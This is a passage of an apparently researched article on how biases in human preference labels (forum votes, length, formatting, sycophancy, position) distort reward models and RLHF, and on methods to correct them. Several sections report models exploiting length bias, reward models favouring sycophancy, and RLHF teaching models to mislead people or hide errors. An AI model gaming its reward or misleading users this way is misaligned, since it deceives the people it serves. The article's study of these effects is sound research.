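| 7 | 11–21 | 8 |
| 63 | 90–180 | 64 |

Suppose an accepted answer has 7 votes and a rival has 10. The accepted answer wins under the 2021 rule and loses under *WorldPM*'s, so the two data sets contain opposite labels for the same pair. Neither rule is based on a measurement of how well acceptance indicates quality. Askers' biases have more influence under the 2021 rule, while *WorldPM*'s gives more influence to voters' biases.

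Rounding also removes many close comparisons. Under the 2021 rule, all unaccepted answers with 5 to 10 votes have the same rating, so no pair can contain two of them. An accepted answer in that range, however, beats all the others in it. Acceptance therefore decides many comparisons in which voters were nearly indifferent.

Ready-made data sets have made this kind of training easy. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired* contains more than 10 million examples, with at most ten pairs per question. Without a limit, a question with 20 answers could supply 190 pairs, and one undeserved winner could appear in 19 of them. The limit does not remove the advantage of answering early. Stanford's set of Reddit preferences records the time between comments so that developers can account for this advantage.

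Askell and colleagues trained models on forum pairs before training them on a small number of labels for the target task. This first stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learn from fewer labels. It helped more when the researchers discarded the ranking between answers and trained the model only to tell "good" posts from "bad" ones. With 500 labelled pairs for the target task, models trained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the ranking. The researchers suspect that a model often has to unlearn the forum's exact ranking before it can learn a new one.

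They also found that training on forum preferences transferred poorly unless the model learned to imitate the preferred posts at the same time. They hypothesize that a model trained only to pick the preferred post relies on trivial features such as length. They did not test this directly, but later work on *WorldPM* supports it.

### What models learn from forum votes

A model trained only on upvotes can rank AI answers worse than chance. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts and used it to score answers from ChatGPT and from people. The model gave ChatGPT's answers low scores, although human annotators preferred them to the top-voted human answers 57% of the time.

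The researchers then collected human judgements on AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions, with at least three annotators per pair. They compared the majority's choice with the choices of models trained on different data:

| Training data | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 38.3% |
| Upvotes, plus irrelevant answers as bad examples | 34.2% |
| The same, plus ChatGPT answers written with and without sources | 56.5% |
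| All six kinds of training pair | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 as judge, for comparison | 65.4% |

Random guessing would agree with the annotators 50% of the time. A model at 38.3% has learned something about the answers, since reversing its choices would raise its agreement to 61.7%. The patterns it learned from human posts seem to predict the opposite of what people prefer in AI answers. For example, 94% of the human judgements favoured GPT-4 over ChatGPT, but the upvote model agreed with the annotators on only 28% of those pairs.

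Agreement jumped when the training data first included answers written by an AI model. This suggests that unfamiliar style caused much of the problem and biased votes only part of it. On another set of AI answers, the model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes matched human choices 51.1% of the time, while a rule that always picked the longer answer matched them 56.7% of the time.

*WorldPM* shows that much larger models can learn more from similar data. The Qwen team trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, then tested the models on answers with deliberately inserted flaws, tasks with checkable solutions, and human and AI preferences.

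All the models became better at spotting the inserted flaws as they trained on more data. The largest model improved on all six tests with known answers, which included mathematics and programming, while the smallest improved on none. Votes therefore contain information about correctness, but a small model may not be able to extract it. This could explain much of the difference from Rosset and colleagues' result, since their upvote model had only about 220 million parameters.

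The programming results are limited because most programming tests check only whether code works. Stack Overflow's votes did not separate secure answers from insecure ones, so training on votes would teach even a very large model little about the difference.

Preferring longer answers was one of the first things the models learned. Early in training, one model agreed with the votes on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. With more data, its accuracy rose slowly on the pairs won by the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the others. When the models selected the best of 256 answers, the selected answers became shorter as training went on.

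More forum data did not make the models better at predicting human or AI preferences, including Arena's votes, GPT-4's choices and the ratings of trained annotators. The researchers suggest that their models were becoming less sensitive to style while some of these judges still rewarded it. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more training data still did not help. They leave this as an open question.

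Models trained on pairs of answers separated by one or two votes did about as well as models trained on pairs separated by eleven or more. On most tests the differences were small and went in no consistent direction. I would expect wide margins to help more if they mainly reflected large differences in quality. Early votes and page position can also produce wide margins, which may be why they didn't help more.

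### The case for upvotes on subjective questions

Votes may be most useful where no correct answer exists. *AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,350 questions from Reddit forums for practical advice, such as how to find out a girlfriend's ring size without asking her. Threads averaged 8.9 answers and 164 upvotes. The researchers argue that a handful of paid annotators would impose their own tastes on such questions, while hundreds of voters come closer to a majority view.

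To check this, they asked people to compare answers from the same thread. The raters preferred the top-voted answer to the second-ranked answer 67% of the time, and to the last-ranked 83%. This is good evidence that votes track what people like, but it does not show that the advice works. The raters could also share the voters' bias toward funny or sympathetic replies.

The order of the lower answers was less useful. A model trained on the top four or five answers predicted rankings slightly better than one trained on all of them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the advantage of posting first. But the last three answers in a thread averaged only 2.4, 1.8 and 0.5 upvotes, so chance alone could have changed their order.

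Votes also left out ethical considerations that the developers wanted. When GPT-4 and a model trained on the votes disagreed about which advice was better, the researchers asked people why the voters' favourite was better. Ethics was the main reason in 20% of the cases that GPT-4 got right, but in only 2% of those that the vote-trained model got right.

This omission mattered when the researchers trained language models to give advice. Human evaluators preferred the advice after reinforcement learning, but it scored as more harmful on a separate safety measure. DPO improved the advice with less damage to safety. The researchers had deliberately included threads from a forum for unethical tips, so ordinary data would probably do less harm. Still, training a model on what voters reward can make it worse at something they overlook.

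### Whether reward models exaggerate human biases

Reward models often seem more biased than the people whose choices they learned from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on pairs of answers that differed in one feature. The models favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1%. Across all the features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

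Comparing such percentages with human choice rates can mislead, because people's choices vary while a reward model always ranks the same two answers the same way. In the earlier example, labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A perfectly accurate reward model scores the longer answer 0.41 points higher, so it ranks that answer first every time. It would appear to favour length in 100% of pairs, even though it correctly predicts that people will choose the longer answer in 60%.

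The same problem affects a finding in *WorldPM*. *WorldPM* reports that its models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the human votes did, and interprets this as excessive reliance on style. In the example above, the correlation would be 0.2 for the labellers and 1 for the accurate reward model. A fairer test would compare the probability that a reward model assigns to each choice with how often people make that choice. Disagreement with the human majority is stronger evidence of error, because it doesn't depend on how consistent individual people are.

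A reward model that learns the 60% preference accurately can still amplify it. If a developer uses the model to choose between the two equally good answers, it will pick the longer one 100% of the time.

Newer reward models appear to be less sycophantic. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five models and found statistically significant sycophancy in all of them, but much less in the four newer ones than in the older one.

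Replacing human labellers with an AI model does not necessarily remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Google Gemma model labelled answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a set of written principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. Yet a reward model fitted to the resulting preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight. Instructing a labeller to avoid a cue may therefore not be enough to stop the cue from affecting the labels.

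### Length, confidence and hidden errors in trained models

Longer answers were the first effect of training that researchers noticed. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues showed that chosen answers in preference data tend to be longer, which lets reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality. Eisenstein and colleagues then found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers in the labels.

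The skew can be quite small. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that a rule favouring the longer answer matches 57.1% of human choices on Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. If the answers were otherwise equal, training at β = 0.1 would turn a 57.1% preference into one of about 95%. Some of those longer answers deserved to win, so the 95% figure shows how strong the effect could be and is not a forecast.

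Models can also become wordier without any human bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training in which an AI grader checks answers against a list of criteria. Of the total weight, 90.2% went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and longer answers met more of these criteria. Adding a paragraph could earn points but would rarely lose any. A model's wordiness therefore doesn't prove that its labellers liked long answers.

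Correcting one bias may strengthen another. The same study finds that correcting for length is most likely to redirect training towards sycophancy and expressed confidence.

The effect on confidence is harder to measure, but the formula shows what a slight dislike of hedging could do. Suppose a model hedges in 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and labellers prefer the version without the hedge 55% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. After training at β = 0.1, the model hedges in 17% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. The remaining hedges are a more reliable sign of error than before, but 83% of wrong answers now have no hedge, up from 40%.

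This assumes that labellers penalise useful and useless hedges equally. Labellers who can check an answer might reward a hedge when the answer is wrong, and training would then improve the model's warnings.

Training can also make errors harder to find. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF can teach language models to mislead people. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites this finding as one reason for concern about human feedback. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because labellers mark down the errors they notice, and the ones they miss become a larger share of the errors that remain.

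In this invented case, labellers cannot tell a hidden error from a correct answer. They prefer either one to an obvious error 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point. The developer trains at β = 0.5.

| Type of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 88% |
| Obvious error | 24% | 4% |
| Hidden error | 6% | 8% |

The trained model is much more accurate, and most users would be better off with it. But hidden errors rose from a fifth of all errors to about two thirds, so a user who relied on spotting mistakes would catch only 35% of them, down from 80% before training. The number of hidden errors rose slightly too, because training moved probability away from obvious errors and spread it across all the answers that looked correct.

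### Why accuracy tests can miss bad labels

Developers commonly check a reward model by measuring its pairwise accuracy, or how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. To test how well this measure detects bad labels, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Wu then trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

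When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped, and fell to chance only when half were swapped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was much more sensitive, halving with about 16% of the labels swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, swapping 10% of the labels at random reduces A's share to 68%, and swapping 30% reduces it to 59%. Most labels still favor A, so a model with enough data ranks the pair correctly. But the gap between the model's scores for A and B shrinks from 1 point to 0.78 and then to 0.37. Accuracy barely changes because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

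A smaller gap can still matter for training because, with β unchanged, the penalty for drifting counts for more relative to the reward, and the model learns less from the labels. Wu also tested best-of-N selection on 200 prompts, judging the results with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than choosing at random. Yet the corrupted reward model's scores for its chosen answers kept rising as N increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

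Reward correlated more strongly with answer length when the labels were less informative. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, although Wu uses different symbols for the two correlations, so they may not be directly comparable. Swapping half the labels removes all the information in them, including any about length, so the second correlation must come from the model or the way it trains. This is another reason not to blame labellers for every biased reward model.

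Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels again, this time choosing either the pairs with the clearest winners or the closest pairs. Most of the signal remained after the clear pairs were swapped, but nearly all of it was lost when the close pairs were. Cues such as length should have the most influence on close pairs, because those answers differ little in quality. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and a cue would reverse only some of them.

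Random swaps are also a poor model of bias in general, because they do not consistently favour any kind of answer. Bias can be even harder to detect with an accuracy test. Suppose the same people label the test pairs, and they choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. On those pairs, a reward model that ignores length matches 50% of the labels, while one that always picks the longer answer matches 60% and so scores higher.

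Wu describes a real case in which bad labels escaped notice. Correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

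## How to collect and correct labels

Developers can reduce a bias by keeping the cue that causes it away from labellers, or by estimating the cue's effect afterwards and subtracting it. Keeping the cue away is more reliable, but a labelling tool can do this only for cues outside the answer, for example by hiding votes and shuffling answers. Labellers will still see how long an answer is and how confident it sounds.

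### Randomising order and hiding scores

Suppose labellers choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If a tool always lists the answers in the same order, that order will determine which answer labellers appear to prefer. If half the labellers see each order, they choose A 55% of the time overall.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, A is better by about 0.22 points, while its position adds or subtracts 0.63. Position therefore affects each choice almost three times as much as quality does, but its effects cancel out in the average.

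Randomising the order takes almost no effort, but each label is still just as biased, so small differences in quality take many labels to detect. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating the win rate of a close pair to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to 97 labels. Estimating A's 55% win rate to within 5 points would take about 380. Most open data sets have one label per pair, so developers should also record which order each labeller saw and use a regression across many pairs to estimate the effect of position.

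The 2018 experiment with an imitation Stack Exchange page tested how stable position-averaged choices are. Burghardt and colleagues averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions where it had appeared, then compared these averages between versions of the page:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two answers on the page vs eight, scores hidden | 0.58 |
| Two answers on the page vs eight, invented scores shown | 0.74 |
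| Scores hidden vs shown, two answers | 0.67 |
| Scores hidden vs shown, eight answers | 0.80 |

Workers' averaged choices were fairly stable even when the page changed a lot. But the first two rows cover only the two oldest answers to each question. If every worker saw the same ten questions, that is just 20 answers, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.74 could easily be chance. Stable choices can also be biased, since workers who always picked the longer answer would produce high correlations.

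Burghardt and colleagues suggest that a site could show new answers in random order without scores, and later rank them by their popularity averaged across positions. The drawback is that early readers can't use votes to find a good answer. Dev and colleagues suggest hiding votes and reputation until people have voted, or delaying the vote, but say that researchers still need to study the effects. Hiding earlier verdicts from paid labellers doesn't have this drawback, because they aren't looking for help with a problem.

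Order may matter little when people compare two chatbot answers side by side. On Compar:IA, the French comparison site, Zilinskas and colleagues found that the model in position A won 49.94% of decisive votes. Some visitors could still favour position A if others favour position B enough to balance them out.

### Giving labellers more time

Asking people to rate an answer after they have used it or seen a simulated outcome addresses the problem of people choosing an answer before checking it. An easier measure is to make sure they have at least read both answers.

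In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then invited people to vote between the chatbots' answers. They counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. This and other filters removed 394 of the 1,685 first-round votes (23%).

Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. These checks catch people who aren't reading at all, but someone who skims both answers and picks the one with more bullet points will pass. A reading-time rule therefore guards better against votes based on first impressions, although a slow voter may still choose by length.

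### Scoring correctness apart from style

A single question such as "Which answer is better?" lets a labeller favour tone over accuracy without anyone noticing. Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into separate dimensions and choosing labellers to suit each one. For a question about medicine, a pharmacist could check the dose, and a sample of patients could judge whether the answer is clear and kind.

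The wording of the question should also match the labellers' role. "Given what you know, is this true?" suits labellers who are giving evidence about a fact, while "Which best fits company policy?" suits labellers who are applying the designers' rules.

Even when annotators score each quality separately, one quality may still influence their score for another. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues checked specifically for factual errors, but still missed more of them when the writing was assertive. To reduce this effect, one person could rewrite each claim in neutral language before another checks it. This would take longer, and the rewriter could accidentally change the claim.

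Developers must also decide how to combine the scores. If one answer is clearer and the other has fewer errors, developers can't tell from the labels how much clarity is worth one error.

### Choosing a different judge

| Judge | Bias it addresses | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without the asker's stake | Favouring agreement | A second person, and delays in live conversations | May not know what would work for the asker |
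| Subject expert | Missing errors that need expertise to notice | High pay and slow checking | Can share other people's taste for length |
| Automatic checker | Accepting answers that only look correct | Someone must write the tests | Misses anything the tests don't cover |

The evidence for using a judge without a stake is indirect. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena's voters favoured agreement much more than the paid workers who labelled HH-RLHF did, but the two groups judged different questions. An independent judge still sees the asker's opinion if the question contains it. Removing that opinion before judging would be a stronger safeguard on factual questions, but on personal matters it could remove information the judge needs.

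Experts notice some errors that others miss. Judges with PhD-level training penalised scientific answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. But the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* tended to favour longer answers, so expertise doesn't necessarily remove a preference for length. Experts can also undervalue the emotional support that some people asking health questions want.

An automatic security checker could have caught the Stack Overflow code that turned off a security check, but testing whether the program ran would not have.

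Coyne points out that choosing experts makes sense if labels are evidence about a difficult fact, but not if they are meant to give the public a say. Giving the public a say requires a random or representative group. Agreement between labellers is a useful check on factual labels, but a representative group may disagree because the public does, and discarding the minority's labels would exclude part of the public.

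### Changing labellers' beliefs about the model

A labeller's choice can depend on what they think the model can do. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but one that drives badly may go over the edge. A labeller who overestimates the car may therefore train it to take a road it can't handle.

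Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether they could change such beliefs in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. The car drove legally in both videos of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

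After quality checks, the researchers analysed 46 people per group. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes is about 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious one than the less cautious one.

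Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The experiment shows that beliefs affect choices, but it doesn't show that a developer can improve on saying nothing. The researchers also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels may differ.

A separate simulation tested whether accurate beliefs about an agent's error rate help. The agent crossed a grid with dangerous edges while making some of its moves at random. When half of its moves were random, it scored −7.4 on average if the simulated preferences were based on the right error rate, and −8.5 if they were based on an error rate of zero. Accurate beliefs usually, but not always, gave the best result.

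Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a model's known limitations, or regularly showing them how the current version behaves. For a chatbot, this could help when labellers choose between rewriting a whole program at once and making small changes that are easier to check. This information seems less useful for length or flattery, where the problem isn't a mistaken belief about the model's abilities. It could also do harm, because people who hear that a model is an expert may trust its confident mistakes more.

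### Weighting votes after the fact

Once people have voted, a site can give some votes less weight. Chen, Dasgupta and Yang (2012), in *Vote calibration in community question-answering systems*, studied signs of biased voting on Yahoo! Answers, including attempts to game the system. They point out that earlier work usually gave every vote the same weight.

Suppose an answer has ten votes, but six come from accounts that vote for everything its author writes. If calibration reduces those six to a fifth of a vote each, the total falls to 5.2, and a rival with seven ordinary votes wins. Calibration requires the site to know who cast each vote, and it risks discounting votes from honest fans of a good author. It also can't remove a bias that all voters share, such as a preference for long answers, because no voter stands out as biased.

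Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for differences in how many people see each answer by dividing each vote by the probability that a visitor read the answer. Suppose 90% of visitors read the top answer, which gets 18 votes, and 30% read the third answer, which gets 9. The weighted totals are 18 / 0.9 = 20 and 9 / 0.3 = 30, so the third answer did better among the people who read it.

The method becomes unreliable for answers that hardly anyone reads. If only 2% of visitors read an answer, a single vote counts as 50. The method also corrects only for how many people read each answer, not for their tendency to trust answers placed higher on the page.

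*Re-Ranking Voting-Based Answers by Discarding User Behavior Biases* models attention and quality together. It estimates how an answer's position and appearance affect the attention it gets, then ranks answers with those effects removed. The correction is intended mainly for questions with too few votes to rank answers reliably.

All of these methods need good estimates of the bias. Dev and colleagues warn that sites relying on earlier estimates would have corrected too little for reputation and position. A site could get better estimates of position bias, though not of reputation bias, by showing a small share of visitors the answers in random order.

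### Keeping only later comments that won

The Stanford Human Preferences data set uses a simpler correction for the advantage of posting early. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer forums on Reddit, on subjects from cooking to law. A pair qualifies only if the later comment has the higher score. Its win then can't come from a head start. (One line in the data set's description states the rule backwards, but the rest of the description makes the direction clear.)

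The rule discards a lot of data, as this invented thread shows:

| Comment | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 40 |
| B | 9:30 | 12 |
| C | 10:00 | 25 |
| D | 12:00 | 5 |

The four comments form six pairs, and the rule keeps only one, C over B. It discards all three of A's wins, although A may be the best comment. Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can never be the preferred one.

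The rule can also create a bias. The preferred comment is always the later one, so anything typical of late comments helps to predict the label. If people who post later tend to write more, a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to favour length even if no reader did. The data set records the time between comments, but a developer can't use it to correct the bias without the discarded pairs, because posting order predicts every label in the remaining pairs.

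The rule doesn't correct most other biases, such as those of voters who reward jokes, length or agreement. Stanford acknowledges that visible scores can attract more votes, so the labels may differ from those of people voting independently. It also warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one.

Stanford suggests that developers may want to keep only pairs with a clear winner and limit the number from each post. In a test on data from a cooking forum, it trained a model only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per post. The model was more accurate on pairs with closer scores. *WorldPM*, by contrast, found little benefit from wide margins. Stanford applied both restrictions at once, so the limit per post may explain part of its improvement.

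### Style control on leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards use a regression called style control to adjust for length and formatting. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of model A − strength of model B + Σ γ × style gap)

Each feature, such as length or bold text, has its own style gap between the two answers and its own coefficient γ. The regression estimates the coefficients and the models' strengths together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

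Arena and *RSI Arena* measure the length gap as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so 300 words against 100 counts the same as 600 against 200. They then rescale the gaps so that one unit is one standard deviation.

Suppose a wordy model beats a concise one in 60% of votes, a lead of about 0.41 points. If its answers are typically one standard deviation longer and the length coefficient γ is 0.39, length accounts for nearly the whole lead, and the two models rank about level after the adjustment. The regression can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same model writes answers of different lengths against different opponents.

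The coefficients vary a lot between sets of votes. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round | Arena, 2024 | Compar:IA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Headings | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 | 0.07 |
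| Bold text | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With a coefficient of 0.39, a one-unit lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. The Compar:IA figures, converted here from odds, are not directly comparable with the others.

The *RSI Arena* estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, which helps explain why the effect of bold text disappeared in the second round. Another reason is that long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the regression splits a shared effect among these features. On Compar:IA, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when it was the only style feature in the model, 19% when the other formatting features were included, and 11% when length and language were added as well. The coefficients are therefore poor guides to how much people like each feature.

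One coefficient may also not suit every subject. In Compar:IA's formatting-only analysis, bold text was associated with 64% higher odds in politics but 15% in education. Estimates for small subjects are rough, but if the difference is real, an average coefficient would correct too little in politics and too much in education.

Style control can change rankings a lot. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, a chatbot made by NVIDIA led the best agent-trained chatbot by 21 points, and style control cut the lead to one point. But *Copilot Arena* (2025), which compares code-completion models, adjusted for length and response time and found little change in its broad tiers.

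### Separating length from quality in reward models

An uncorrected bias in a reward model can change how a chatbot writes, whereas a wrong adjustment on a leaderboard misplaces a model in the ranking. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a language model trained with a reward model whose English labels favoured longer answers. The language model's answers became much longer than those the reward model was trained on, and the researchers suspect that it exploited the labels' preference for length. A model trained with their multilingual reward model wrote slightly shorter answers than it had before that training.

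One way to prevent this is to give the reward model two parts:

reward = quality score + w × length

The developer fits both parts to the labels, then uses only the quality score for fine-tuning. But the neural network that produces the quality score takes the whole answer as input, so it can learn to score longer answers higher. The developer therefore has to penalise any correlation between the quality score and length, even though better answers may be longer.

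The developer can also balance the data. If the longer answer won 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, the developer can discard 2,000 of those wins at random, leaving 4,000 wins for longer answers and 4,000 for shorter ones. Length alone no longer predicts the label. This method removes a fifth of the data and assumes that longer answers are better exactly half the time.

Correcting for length alone can push training towards other cues, such as agreement and expressed confidence, so it is safer to adjust for several cues together. In *WorldPM*, adjusting for both length and formatting worked better than adjusting for either alone.

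Filtering out uncertain labels can make the problem worse. Lin and colleagues train an initial reward model, measure the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and retrain on the pairs with the largest gaps. When GPT-4 judged these pairs repeatedly, its choices were more consistent and matched the original labels more often. Language models trained with the filtered data also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4.

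But a large gap can reflect bias as well as quality. Suppose better quality adds 0.8 points and greater length also adds 0.8. If the better answer is longer, the gap is 1.6 and the filter keeps the pair, but if it is shorter, the two effects cancel and the filter removes the pair. The remaining data then lack the examples that would teach a reward model to tell length and quality apart. GPT-4 also tends to favour longer answers, so using it as the judge might not reveal this problem.

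### Removing inconsistent raters

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether people have stable preferences before combining their ratings. In the PRISM data, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100, someone gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that was worded differently.

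The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Inconsistency was therefore not just random error that would cancel out in a large group.

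The changed verdicts aren't necessarily corrections, because the study had no independent measure of harm. Some majorities would also flip if the researchers removed the same number of people at random. The rating scale may produce part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. Filtering could then favour strict raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

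Consistency tests can help if the developer matches them to the problem. Repeating an item after a delay detects unstable judgements, rewording it detects sensitivity to phrasing, and swapping the order of two answers detects a preference for one position. None of these tests catches a rater who reliably prefers longer answers, or two raters who understand "helpful" differently but each apply their own meaning consistently.

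Repeating every item would be expensive, so the researchers suggest repeating a small set first. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't save money by screening people in advance. Developers also have to plan for repeats before collecting labels, because they can't check whether a person contradicted themselves without a rater identifier. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, existing data sets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters.

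### Letting an AI judge discount biased labels

A newer method discounts individual labels instead of removing people. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a reliability factor b to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = σ(b × (r_A − r_B)), where b = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets where the discounting starts, and k sets how sharply it increases. A label with b near zero has almost no effect on the reward model.

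Suppose three people choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, and the AI judge sets D at 0.9 for the first three labels and 0.1 for the fourth. With θ = 0.5 and k = 5, each biased label gets a b of about 0.12 and the correct one gets 0.88, so the correct label outweighs the three biased ones combined.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger well-known reasoning errors. They made 75% of the training labels favour the biased answer. The language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and 1.7% of the time after ordinary training. With the adjustment, it chose correctly 67.6% of the time.

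The improvement depended on how accurately the judge recognised each type of bias. The gain was over 80 percentage points for all 21 types that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. The method also still needs some trusted answers, because the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse cases where the judge was systematically wrong.

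These were textbook errors with known solutions, and the researchers created the biased labels themselves. Bias toward long or agreeable answers is harder to correct, because such an answer may also be the best one. And a judge that shares the labellers' bias won't discount their labels.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it can be paternalistic for an AI model to decide that people didn't mean what they chose, but say they apply the method only where psychologists have repeatedly found that people reason badly. That defence is good when someone misjudges a probability, but it would be weak if the model discounted a grieving person's preference for a kind reply.

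### When a cue carries real quality

The main objection to adjusting for a cue is that it can also remove real quality. If extra length makes answers better by k and also earns an undeserved bonus of w, a regression on votes estimates k + w, and the adjustment subtracts both. Suppose the length coefficient is 0.25, of which 0.15 reflects useful content. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' then loses 0.15 of the score it deserved, or about 26 points on Arena's rating scale.

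*RSI Arena* offers a possible example. Between rounds, each agent received the votes on its chatbot and trained it further. The median answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) to 508. Its deficit against NVIDIA's chatbot shrank from 207 points to 35 even with style control. Answers of 61 tokens probably left out a lot, so much of the extra length may have been useful. If so, style control may have hidden part of the improvement. The gain that remained after style control could also mean that it removed too little of the preference for length.

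Comparisons with capability tests don't show that adjusted rankings are more accurate. Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The correlation was 0.70 when the ranking was adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 when it was also adjusted for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven measures that Zilinskas and colleagues examined, but none of the differences was statistically clear. The index also had no scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, which moved a lot on the live leaderboard.

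Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings with and without the adjustment and stating what the adjustment removes. This is sensible for a leaderboard, since readers can see how much a model's place depends on its style. But it doesn't help a developer who must choose one reward for training.

For training, adjusting too much for length is easier to justify than adjusting too little. Longer answers in the labeled data may be more useful, but a model that learns to earn reward through length can keep adding words after it has run out of useful things to say. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* result shows that training can push length beyond the range in the data, where longer answers may no longer be better. Adjusting too much can also do harm, because the model may leave out a necessary warning or step.

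The best solution is to estimate w separately. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest experiments that vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers. If bold text wins more votes when the words are the same, the developer can subtract that effect and keep the rest of the coefficient. Subtracting it can still remove something useful, because bold text can make an answer easier to follow. Adding pure padding to answers would give a similar estimate for length, and reversing the asker's stated opinion would give one for agreement with the asker on factual questions.
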